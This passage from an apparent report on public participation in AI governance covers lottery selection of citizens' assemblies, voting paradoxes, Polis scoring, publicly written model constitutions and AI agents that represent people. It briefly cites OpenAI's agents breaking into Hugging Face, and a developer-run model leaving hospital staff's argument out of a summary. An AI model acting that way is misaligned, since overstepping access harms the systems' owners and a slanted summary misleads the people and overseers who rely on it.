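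The organisers can raise that chance by choosing more young people without degrees. Each of them counts towards both quotas, which frees a seat for an older graduate. The volunteers least likely to be chosen have the best chance when panels average 17.5 young people without degrees. The organisers could achieve this, for example, by drawing a panel with 17 half the time and one with 18 the other half.

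| Volunteers | Number | Chance if organisers draw people without degrees first | Chance if they make the lowest chance as high as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, no degree | 100 | 10% | 17.5% |
| 40 or over, no degree | 100 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Under 40, degree | 100 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 40 or over, degree | 700 | 1.4% | 2.5% |

Real assemblies may have six or seven sets of quotas, so nobody could work this out by hand. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that can. It raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest odds of drawing each one. It then adds the panel that would help most and recalculates, repeating this until no further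 panel would help. Finally, it draws one of the panels at those odds.

Flanigan and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from ten assemblies. In one, 825 people had volunteered for 75 seats, so an equal chance of selection would have been 9.1 per cent. Under the older method they compared it with, the volunteers least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 per cent. The new algorithm raised the lowest chance to 2.4 per cent. In the typical assembly, nearly half the volunteers had a lower chance under the old method than anyone had under the new one. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

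Giving people more equal chances of a seat can still produce an unbalanced panel. In the example above, only two or three members are older people without degrees, even though the panel meets both quotas. Organisers who want more of them can set a quota for that combination, but the chances of a seat will then be less equal.

Volunteers also have to trust software that most of them can't check. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) therefore studied a lottery in which the computer prepares a list of panels that are all equally likely to be drawn. Organisers could publish 1,000 numbered panels and draw three numbered balls in front of an audience. A volunteer on 25 of the panels would know that her chance of selection was 2.5 per cent.

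Even a well-chosen panel can lose its balance before the first meeting if members drop out, for example because a child falls ill or a shift changes. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States and found that young people, ethnic minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before knowing who will drop out. Some pick a complete second panel with the same mix as the first.

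That mix of alternates may not match the members who drop out. If 20 members without degrees each have a 30 per cent chance of dropping out and 20 graduates each have a 10 per cent chance, the organisers should expect to lose six of the first group and two of the second. Eight alternates split evenly would leave the panel two short of people without degrees. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate many possible sets of absences, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In their tests, this gave better representation with fewer alternates than current practice. They assume that members drop out independently, so a rail strike that kept a whole region at home could still upset the balance.

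### What assemblies on AI have asked for

The Swiss members wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to check whether AI tools meet ethical standards, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a label for work made by people, and more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities where people meet in person. In their opening statement, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to decide on its own.

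In the survey before the assembly, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the proposals deals with when a developer should stop training a model or hold one back. This is partly because the members chose their own issues and were addressing Swiss politicians, who have little control over companies in California. The omission suggests that organisers who want members' views on a pause will have to ask for them directly.

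The EPFL AI Center published the proposals in February 2026 as a basis for discussion, and no public authority had committed to acting on them. On average, the members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. This could be because they had learned more about it, or because the person who taught them much of it works on AI for a living. The organisers had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part, so they could not measure how much of the change the assembly caused.

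Other assemblies have been smaller or more specialised. A jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in Irish healthcare (the Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). Its 25 recommendations included strong legislation, and its members insisted that AI should always work alongside people. An Irish parliamentary committee then recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the call in its second report (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends in early 2024, during its presidency of the European Union (Connected by Data's *Options for a Global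 Citizens Assembly on AI*).

In spring 2026 a one-day event in Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, charities and the wider public. The organisers called it a stakeholder assembly, meaning they sought people from organisations with an interest in the subject rather than a cross-section of the population. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists its main recommendations, including a legal requirement that companies using Scottish health data benefit the public, and a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the whole United Kingdom. The assembly's recommendations are useful as advice from people who know the field, but weaker as evidence of what the Scottish public would want.

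Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum on AI agents with representative samples from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Meta, which builds such agents, worked with Stanford on the forum. The participants were positive about agents but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if they couldn't see what it was doing. They used AI tools more after the forum, which may have helped people who had been too nervous about AI or made them too relaxed about it.

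### Can organisers steer the result?

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the timetable, so they can influence an assembly without telling anyone how to vote. The Swiss members asked for secure public funding for AI research and named EPFL, their host, as one place it should go. The Edinburgh report called for long-term funding to match the importance of the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts.

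Neither case proves that the hosts pushed for the money. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the Swiss survey, with 57 per cent of respondents confident that they would develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. The Swiss members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But members can only judge the experts they meet, and they may not notice that nobody argued for spending the money on something else.

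France provides a better-studied case. In 2019 the government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven weekends over about nine months. Experts advised on measures and lawyers helped draft them. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, concluded in 2022 that the organisers had a significant influence but left the citizens free to choose. But the government had already set the target, so the convention could discuss how to reach it but had no mandate to change it.

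An AI company that sets an assembly's question could ask how to release a model safely, which assumes that it should release the model at all. One safeguard is to let citizens set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chooses the subjects for later assemblies. Organisers can also give people with opposing interests a joint say over the experts. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to discuss digital technology in autumn 2026. A separate group of specialists checks the quality of the content and the process (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Such a group helps more if its members disagree with each other and can publish their complaints.

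### Do volunteers speak for everyone else?

People who give up two weekends to talk about AI are unusual. The Swiss figures show how they differed from people who only answered the questionnaire, and how far the lottery corrected for those differences.

| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
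| Politically well to the right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The lottery reduced the share of graduates and brought the other two figures closer to those for everyone who had answered. But about nine in ten of those invited did not answer. The organisers suspect that the subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about it, and nobody knows what those people would have said.

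Quotas can correct only for the traits organisers measure. Suppose 40 per cent of the population would accept slower medical progress in return for safer AI, and these people are twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, whatever their age or education. They will make up 57 per cent of the volunteers, so a lottery that balances age and education perfectly will still tend to produce an assembly in which a majority would accept that trade-off before hearing any evidence.

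Organisers can reduce this problem by asking potential members for their opinions on the issue and setting quotas for those opinions. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020, using national polling to set the number of members who were worried about climate change. Organisers can also offer pay, childcare and travel costs, which make it easier for people with little interest or little money to attend. They should also check that the selection is actually random. In 2018 the Irish assembly removed seven members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. All seven had joined after the votes on abortion.

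### Can ordinary people judge a technical subject?

Deliberative polls provide some of the best evidence on how discussion affects people's opinions. Researchers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to discuss balanced briefing material and hear from competing experts, and then survey them again. They can also survey a comparison group that stays at home, which the Swiss organisers did not do.

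In 2019 James Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, and his colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most sharply. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there roughly halved, while the comparison group changed much less. The poll shows that people will reconsider strong opinions when they hear the other side, but not that their new opinions were better, since there is no agreed right answer on immigration.

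In 2017, 64 per cent of the votes in Ireland's citizens' assembly were for allowing abortion without restriction on the reasons, at least early in pregnancy. Many commentators thought this too liberal for the country, but the following year 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, knowing that the government planned to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. An earlier Irish convention differed more from the public, with 79 per cent of its members in favour of same-sex marriage compared with 62 per cent of voters in 2015. A third of that convention's members were politicians, so it was only partly a citizens' assembly.

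In France, by contrast, about 60 per cent of the climate convention's members voted to cut the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour, but a poll found that about three-quarters of the public opposed the change. Giraudet and colleagues found that the convention created agreement among its members but won little support outside it. Its 150 members had spent months learning how hard it was to reach the emissions target, whereas most drivers had heard only the proposal. An assembly's proposal to pause AI development could meet the same reaction from people who use AI at work every day.

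Abortion and speed limits are also easier subjects than AI in that experts agree on more of the facts. Members could listen to doctors who disagreed about abortion but agreed on most of the medical facts. AI researchers disagree about basic facts, such as how likely developers are to lose control of a model, and AI companies keep much of the evidence private. Four days of lectures would not equip anyone to settle questions on which specialists disagree.

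### Values, risks and technical thresholds

Supporters of assemblies can accept this limit by giving citizens a different job from specialists. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because these are not technical questions. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. They also can't choose a response during an emergency, but they can set limits for officials in advance and review afterwards whether officials kept to them.

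When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, an assembly could not have helped engineers find out which servers the agents had reached. But an assembly could decide beforehand that officials may disconnect a dangerous model for 72 hours without a court order but may not read customers' private conversations while they investigate. A later assembly could examine whether the officials followed these rules, provided that the officials and the company had to hand over their records.

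Values and technical judgements are harder to separate when someone has to set a threshold. An assembly might decide that no model should have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of shutting down hospitals across a country. Specialists then have to estimate that chance for a particular model. If three of them put it at 1 in 5,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, the middle estimate would allow the release and the most cautious one would not. Whoever chooses between the estimates decides whether the model is released, and that choice is partly about values because it involves weighing a needless delay against a disaster. An assembly could therefore decide how to treat disagreement among experts, for instance by requiring a delay whenever any of three independent teams finds the risk too high.

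In September 2026 the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that citizens should have a say over the speed of AI development. They object that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will judge models against thresholds that the companies set themselves. This won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a global assembly, independent of both companies and governments.

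Their case depends on the race being like a stag hunt. All the hunters would rather share a stag than catch a hare each, but a hunter will go after a hare if he expects the others to leave. If the comparison is right, developers need confidence in one another more than they need punishment. In the earlier example of five developers, each does better to carry on whatever the others do, and one that carried on while the other four paused would get 4 instead of 2. But if carrying on also meant an expected loss of 3 to itself, from a disaster or a public backlash, it would get only 1 and would prefer to pause with the rest.

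Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on how much each developer fears the consequences for itself. Some clearly fear them more than others, and a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still want to keep racing. An assembly might help the worried developers trust each other by giving them a standard that none of them wrote. It would do little to restrain a developer that isn't worried, which would need some other reason to comply.

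### Five ways to hold a global assembly

In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore says she would ideally hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one, but doubts there is time. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five templates for global deliberation, several of which would be quicker.

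The most familiar of the five is an independent global assembly. There is no world register of addresses from which to draw its members, so in 2021 the organisers of a global climate assembly picked 100 points on a map at random, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen, and asked local organisations to recruit people nearby. A group of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 35 members from India and China together and four from the United States. That is fair to individuals, but the US government might take little notice of the assembly. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to disagree with their governments, even with no officials in the room.

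In a second template, citizens review the work of experts and governments, such as a scientific report on AI or the outcome of a summit. This needs less preparation because the evidence and the timetable already exist, but it leaves the agenda to the people who wrote the report. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance would be an obvious place to try it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue in July 2026.

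Another option is to hold local dialogues in many countries using shared materials. People can then meet close to home and speak their own language, and those in a Kenyan village can discuss different problems from those in a Seoul suburb. Someone still has to combine the results, and a central summary may leave out what mattered most to a particular community.

It would be cheaper to add AI to assemblies that are meeting anyway. Brussels did something similar when it devoted its fourth climate assembly to digital technology. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) described a global assembly that was being set up and would begin with climate change. They hoped that such a body could take on AI. But members would have to divide their time between AI and the original subject, and four days is already short.

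The last template uses technology to collect and compare the views of far more people than could meet in one hall. A shop worker who can't spare two weekends might spare 20 minutes on her phone. She would miss most of what the Swiss members had, such as the chance to question an expert and to hear a stranger explain why she was wrong. The organisers would need a fair way to combine thousands of answers into one result.

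## How thousands of opinions are combined into one result

Suppose 10,000 people each spend 20 minutes answering questions about AI on their phones. The organisers then have to turn those answers into a result that a company or government could act on. The same opinions can produce different winners depending on how the organisers count them, so counting votes is less neutral than it seems.

### Why counting is not neutral

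Suppose three people have to decide whether a developer should pause for a year, release a new model to selected customers, or release it to everyone. One of them, Chloe, dislikes privileged access so much that she prefers a pause to a selective release.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Pause | Selective release | General release |
| Boris | Selective release | General release | Pause |
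| Chloe | General release | Pause | Selective release |

A pause beats a selective release by two votes to one, because Amina and Chloe prefer it. A selective release beats a general one with the votes of Amina and Boris, and a general release beats a pause with the votes of Boris and Chloe. So whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the chair first puts the pause against a selective release, and then the winner against a general release, the general release wins. If she starts with the two kinds of release, the pause wins, even though everyone has the same preferences and votes honestly both times.

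In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet three modest-sounding conditions at once. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put the preferred option higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

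In a points system, adding an option that has no chance of winning can change the result. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the pause first, a selective release second and a general release last. Two others rank a selective release first, a general release second and the pause last. The selective release wins with seven points to the pause's six. But if the organisers drop the general release, which nobody ranked first, the pause wins by three votes to two. Someone who wanted a selective release could therefore get it by adding a general release to the ballot.

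Some votes give a result that isn't arbitrary, despite Arrow's theorem. Majority votes don't form a cycle if everyone's views fit on one scale from cautious to bold and people prefer the options nearest their own position. Chloe's views don't fit on that scale. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chapter that starts from Arrow and other critics and concludes that democracies survive by continuing to test and repair their own designs.

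### Votes that show how much people care

Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and the statistician Steven Lalley helped to develop, lets voters show this by spending credits from a fixed budget. Casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four.

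Each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, which discourages people from putting all their credits on one issue. The first vote takes 1 credit and the tenth takes 19, so most voters will stop when their credits would do more good on another issue. In theory, someone who cares twice as much about an issue casts about twice as many votes on it.

Suppose 60 people slightly prefer faster releases and cast one vote each, while 15 hospital workers who fear a cyberattack cast five each. The hospital workers win by 75 votes to 60, although they would lose by 60 to 15 if everyone had one vote. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version of this system, with 100 tokens each, to choose which spending bills to prioritize.

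Quadratic voting is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose four friends each care about a different issue, and each casts 10 votes on their own. If each friend instead agrees to cast 5 votes on each of the four issues, every issue gets 20 votes for the same number of credits. A secret ballot makes such deals harder to enforce, because the friends can't check how the others voted.

False identities are an even bigger problem online. Someone who registers four times gets 400 credits and can cast 40 votes on one issue, 10 from each account. A single account with 400 credits could cast only 20. A developer with billions at stake could afford to pay people to open accounts, so the organisers would have to check identities. That may put off people who don't want to give their names.

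### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis is free software that looks for opinions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Taiwan used it in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, and Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its national climate assembly in 2022. A conversation works like this:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, such as "Companies should have to report accidents involving AI."
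2. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can submit short statements of their own for others to vote on.
3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with each statement's average and uses the table to draw a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
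4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
5. It scores each statement by how much support it has in every group.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation from the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the formula for the score. For each group, the software calculates

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. A statement with no votes at all gets one half from each group.

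Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 900 and a group of 100, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 900 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Y | 80% | 60% | 78% | 0.48 |

X wins a simple count. But its score is 856/902 × 21/102, or about 0.20, while Y's is 721/902 × 61/102, or about 0.48. Y scores higher because most people in both groups support it.

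This protects a small group from a large one, but it also gives the small group something close to a veto. If only two of the 100 agreed with a statement, its score would be at most about 0.03, even if all 900 others agreed with it. That seems fair if the 100 are patients who would lose their treatment, but less fair if they are a company's employees who joined the conversation to block a safety rule.

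The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it split the same 1,000 people into two halves, each with the same mix of opinions, X would score about 0.76 and Y about 0.61. X would then win, even though nobody had changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

Multiplying the groups' levels of support can give the higher score to a statement that most of the larger group did not support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of 70 and a group of 30, with 60 people in total supporting each of two statements. If 60 per cent of each group agrees with the first statement, the product is 0.36. If all 30 in the small group but only 30 of the 70 agree with the second, the product is 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations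 has used in Libya, instead scores a statement by its lowest level of support in any group, so the first statement wins by 60 per cent to 43.

### Who shapes a Polis result

Participants seldom vote on every statement. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports a conversation in which just over 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on AI. They averaged 77 votes each, but there were more than 1,100 statements, so a typical person saw only a small share of them. The software selects which statements each person sees from a pool that the organiser determines.

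*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations. Organisers typically wrote 23 opening statements and could reject any that participants added. In the conversations Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements, though a few very large conversations account for much of that. Polis doesn't tell people whether the organiser has accepted their statement.

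Polis is more likely to show people statements that others have agreed with. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if the two statements divide the groups equally well. An unpopular idea therefore has less chance of finding supporters. A programming error removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, so two conversations about the same subject could have prioritized statements differently depending on when they took place.

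The groups are also hard to check. The software starts each update from the previous grouping, so the result can depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the published data. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim his numbers are better, but he advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting ends.

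This matters most when few people take part. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, used Polis to discuss AI regulation in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online and that the software found five groups. The groups averaged about 21 people, so one person could change the level of support in a typical group by almost five percentage points. The organisers then used the statements that divided people as topics for a workshop in Taipei, where 44 people discussed them and voted again.

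Blair and colleagues propose ways to score statements that do not depend on a single division of participants into groups. One score gives a statement credit for each pair of people who support it, and more credit if the two disagree about other statements. In a Seattle conversation about a $15 minimum wage, the top statement under this score was that the policy was a good but imperfect start on reducing inequality. The top statement under the Polis formula was a worry that customers would face higher prices and spend less. A newspaper could have reported either one as the view that people in Seattle shared.

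In tests by Blair and colleagues, the new scores did better than the Polis formula. They used data from the 2007 French presidential election in which voters could approve of several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the most approval, at 47 per cent, with support from across the political range. The Polis formula ranked him 11th out of 12. When they hid votes to imitate a real conversation, the formula's rankings became unreliable, and with very few votes left they tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full data. The new scores changed much less. Blair and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used election data rather than a Polis conversation. However, they found that people in a typical Polis conversation vote on only about 15 per cent of the statements, and the formula was unreliable when votes were that sparse.

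### Letting the public write a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology, used Polis to let about 1,000 Americans help write rules for an AI model. The sample roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and location, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes per person.

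Polis found two groups, which agreed on most things but split over some questions, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions. About half of the ideas in the resulting "constitution" overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

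Anthropic then trained a small model on the public's rules. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model writes an answer, criticises it according to one of the rules and rewrites it. The model later chooses which of two answers follows the rules better, and these choices guide further training. For comparison, a second model was trained in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, found that the public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and just as good at ordinary tasks. It is less clear how far the model did what the public had asked. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any particular rule. Huang and colleagues also made many decisions themselves when they merged and rewrote statements.

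*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the results as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly fair. Requiring support from both groups protects minorities better than a simple majority does, but only if they are large and united enough for the software to recognise them as a group. Wheelchair users spread across both groups, for example, could still lose every vote.

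The exercise showed that the public could write workable rules, but Anthropic still chose which ones to use, and the effect on its products was small. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution written by its own staff.

### A machine that drafts common ground

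Polis can find a statement that many people support only if someone has already written it. A system called the Habermas Machine writes new statements. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a fair discussion lets the better argument win, whoever makes it.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the machine in the journal *Science* in 2024. Five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The machine then holds a simulated election among the drafts, using a voting rule that can produce a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The five people criticise the winning draft, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

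More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after using it. In a separate trial with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, group members' views also became more alike.

The 56 per cent preference for the machine is modest, and the human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, not trained professionals. A good facilitator could also have done things the machine could not, such as correcting a false claim. The members never spoke to each other, so they missed the conversation that makes a face-to-face assembly valuable.

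People may also like a statement because it is vague. Everyone can support "AI should be developed responsibly", including those who want a ten-year pause and those who want no delay. A group statement is more useful if it settles a specific question, such as how many days a developer must wait after a failed safety test.

### Asking people around the world

Most of these experiments involved one country. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI, bring together about 1,000 people at a time from dozens of countries. Participants answer questions in their own words on the Remesh platform and vote on each other's answers. The organisers can repeat questions every few months, which helps because AI changes so quickly that a single large study may be out of date by the time it is published.

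About 1,000 people can give a rough picture of world opinion, but they are too few to compare many countries. If they came in equal numbers from 60 countries, there would be about 17 from each. Suppose 70 per cent of people in every country supported a rule. By chance alone, it is more likely than not that in at least one country, 7 or fewer of the 17 (at most 41 per cent) would support it. An organiser who scored the rule by its lowest support in any country would then wrongly conclude that a country opposed it. Combining countries into a few regions reduces this error but hides real disagreements between neighbours.

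### Agents that speak for people

People who don't have time to answer every question about AI could let an AI agent answer for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviewed each person and then argued for that person's views in a discussion with four other agents, which represented fictional people. Every participant in the discussion sent one message per round, and another AI system revised a draft policy after each round.

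The group had to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The researchers had first asked agents to write policies, but in 1,000 simulated discussions the agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed. With a budget, the group had to make trade-offs, because more money for one priority meant less for another.

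In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of contributing.

| Process | What the person does | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Takes part in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Gives an interview, and an agent takes part instead | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gives an interview, and one AI system writes the policy | 6.1 |

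Anthis and colleagues say that representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The 68 per cent matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but on the ratings in the table, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Nobody took part in a discussion with other people, so the study can't show whether agents could replace one. When asked, participants split evenly between agents and discussion.

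Participants generally agreed that their agents represented them accurately and said nothing they would not have said themselves. This is encouraging, but it shows only that people recognised their own views. One participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Other research cited by Anthis and colleagues found that agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's leanings as a debate went on.

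An agent also can't reliably predict how a discussion would have changed its owner's mind. Suppose a nurse tells her agent that she wants most of the money to go to medical research. She might change her mind after hearing about a cyberattack on a hospital, but the agent will keep arguing for research because she asked for it. People who took part directly changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent represented them.

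In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got a result closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for exact amounts. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they used Anthropic's Claude rather than any of the four other models. If everyone told their agents to be stubborn, the advantage might disappear, but the discussion would probably get worse. About 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

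Agents could discuss confidential details of a company's security without passing them on to the people they represent, which would be hard to achieve any other way. But those people then couldn't check whether their agents had argued well, and the company might be running the agents.

### Who controls the summary?

Suppose 10,000 people comment on a proposed pause, and 600 of them are hospital staff who explain how an attack could harm their patients. An AI model summarises the comments as "some participants raised practical concerns". This leaves out the staff's argument, which nobody has answered. If a developer that wants to avoid the pause runs the model, nobody outside the company can tell whether the omission was accidental.

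Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, objects for several reasons to giving generative AI a direct part in decisions. Companies generally keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check it for bias. Asking the model to explain a summary doesn't help much, because it will give a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it wrote the summary. Officials can blame the software for a bad decision, or blame the employee they assigned to check its output. Checking properly can take as long as doing the work by hand, so a busy employee may approve what the model wrote without checking it.

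Averaging opinions can cause similar harm without any secrecy. Bao, Huang and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that training a model on average preferences can hide disagreement and leave the model well suited to nobody in particular. The organisations with the most data and computing power also have the most influence over whose preferences are averaged.

One reply is that AI should help people deliberate and leave the decision to them. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes a tool called BCause that turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments for and against each proposal. People can spot a missing argument much more easily on a map than in a prose summary. Parent also wants AI to support deliberation, for example by translating technical arguments into ordinary language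 or asking someone to clarify an ambiguous comment.

But a tool that only assists can still influence the result, because whoever draws the map decides which arguments are important enough to include. In older versions of this method, a person drew the map in front of the group so that anyone could object at once. Parent reports that this works best in medium-sized groups. When people in one experiment made their own maps at different times, some added so much detail about side issues that their maps became almost impossible to read.

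The other reply is that participants can check what the AI has written. Users of the Habermas Machine could criticise its draft, but they had only five opinions to compare it with. With 10,000 comments, each person can tell whether the summary includes her own view but not whether it includes everyone else's. Organisers could instead pick 100 comments at random and ask their writers whether the summary includes their views. If it had left out a view that 5 per cent of people expressed, about five of the 100 would probably object, and the chance of picking nobody with that view would be less than 1 per cent. The sample could still miss much rarer views, so people who weren't picked should also be able to complain.

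To help outsiders believe its summary, a developer could publish the comments, without names, and the instructions it gave the model. Critics could then run the same comments through a different model and compare the results. Gelauff's trouble with Polis shows that publishing the votes is not enough without the software's settings and intermediate steps.

Parent also argues that people come to trust shared rules by helping to make them, so even a perfect summary would lose something if people had taken no part in the discussion. This is a strong argument against sending agents to every meeting, but a weaker one against using software to read 10,000 comments that an official would otherwise have skimmed. The developer also remains free to ignore even a fair and accurate summary.

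## How public decisions gain authority over AI developers

A developer can run an excellent consultation, publish a fair summary and still do what it had already planned. A head teacher has the same freedom if she only asks parents what they think of a new uniform. She could instead promise to adopt their choice unless it costs more than £60, or let an elected committee decide. Only the committee gives parents binding authority, because the head must carry out its decision even if she dislikes it.

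### From advice to control

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes such arrangements with levels numbered from 0 to 5. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where numbered levels show how much of the driving a person has handed over. The paper's levels measure how much power a company or government that could decide alone has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. Its example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people. The definitions in the table come from the paper, and the last column is this report's inference about what outsiders would need to see.

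| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion | Evidence that a company has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company, alone | None needed |
| 1 | The company, after asking the public when and what it likes | A published account of what people said |
| 2 | A public process writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them on grounds fixed in advance | The grounds, published before the result, and a reason for each veto |
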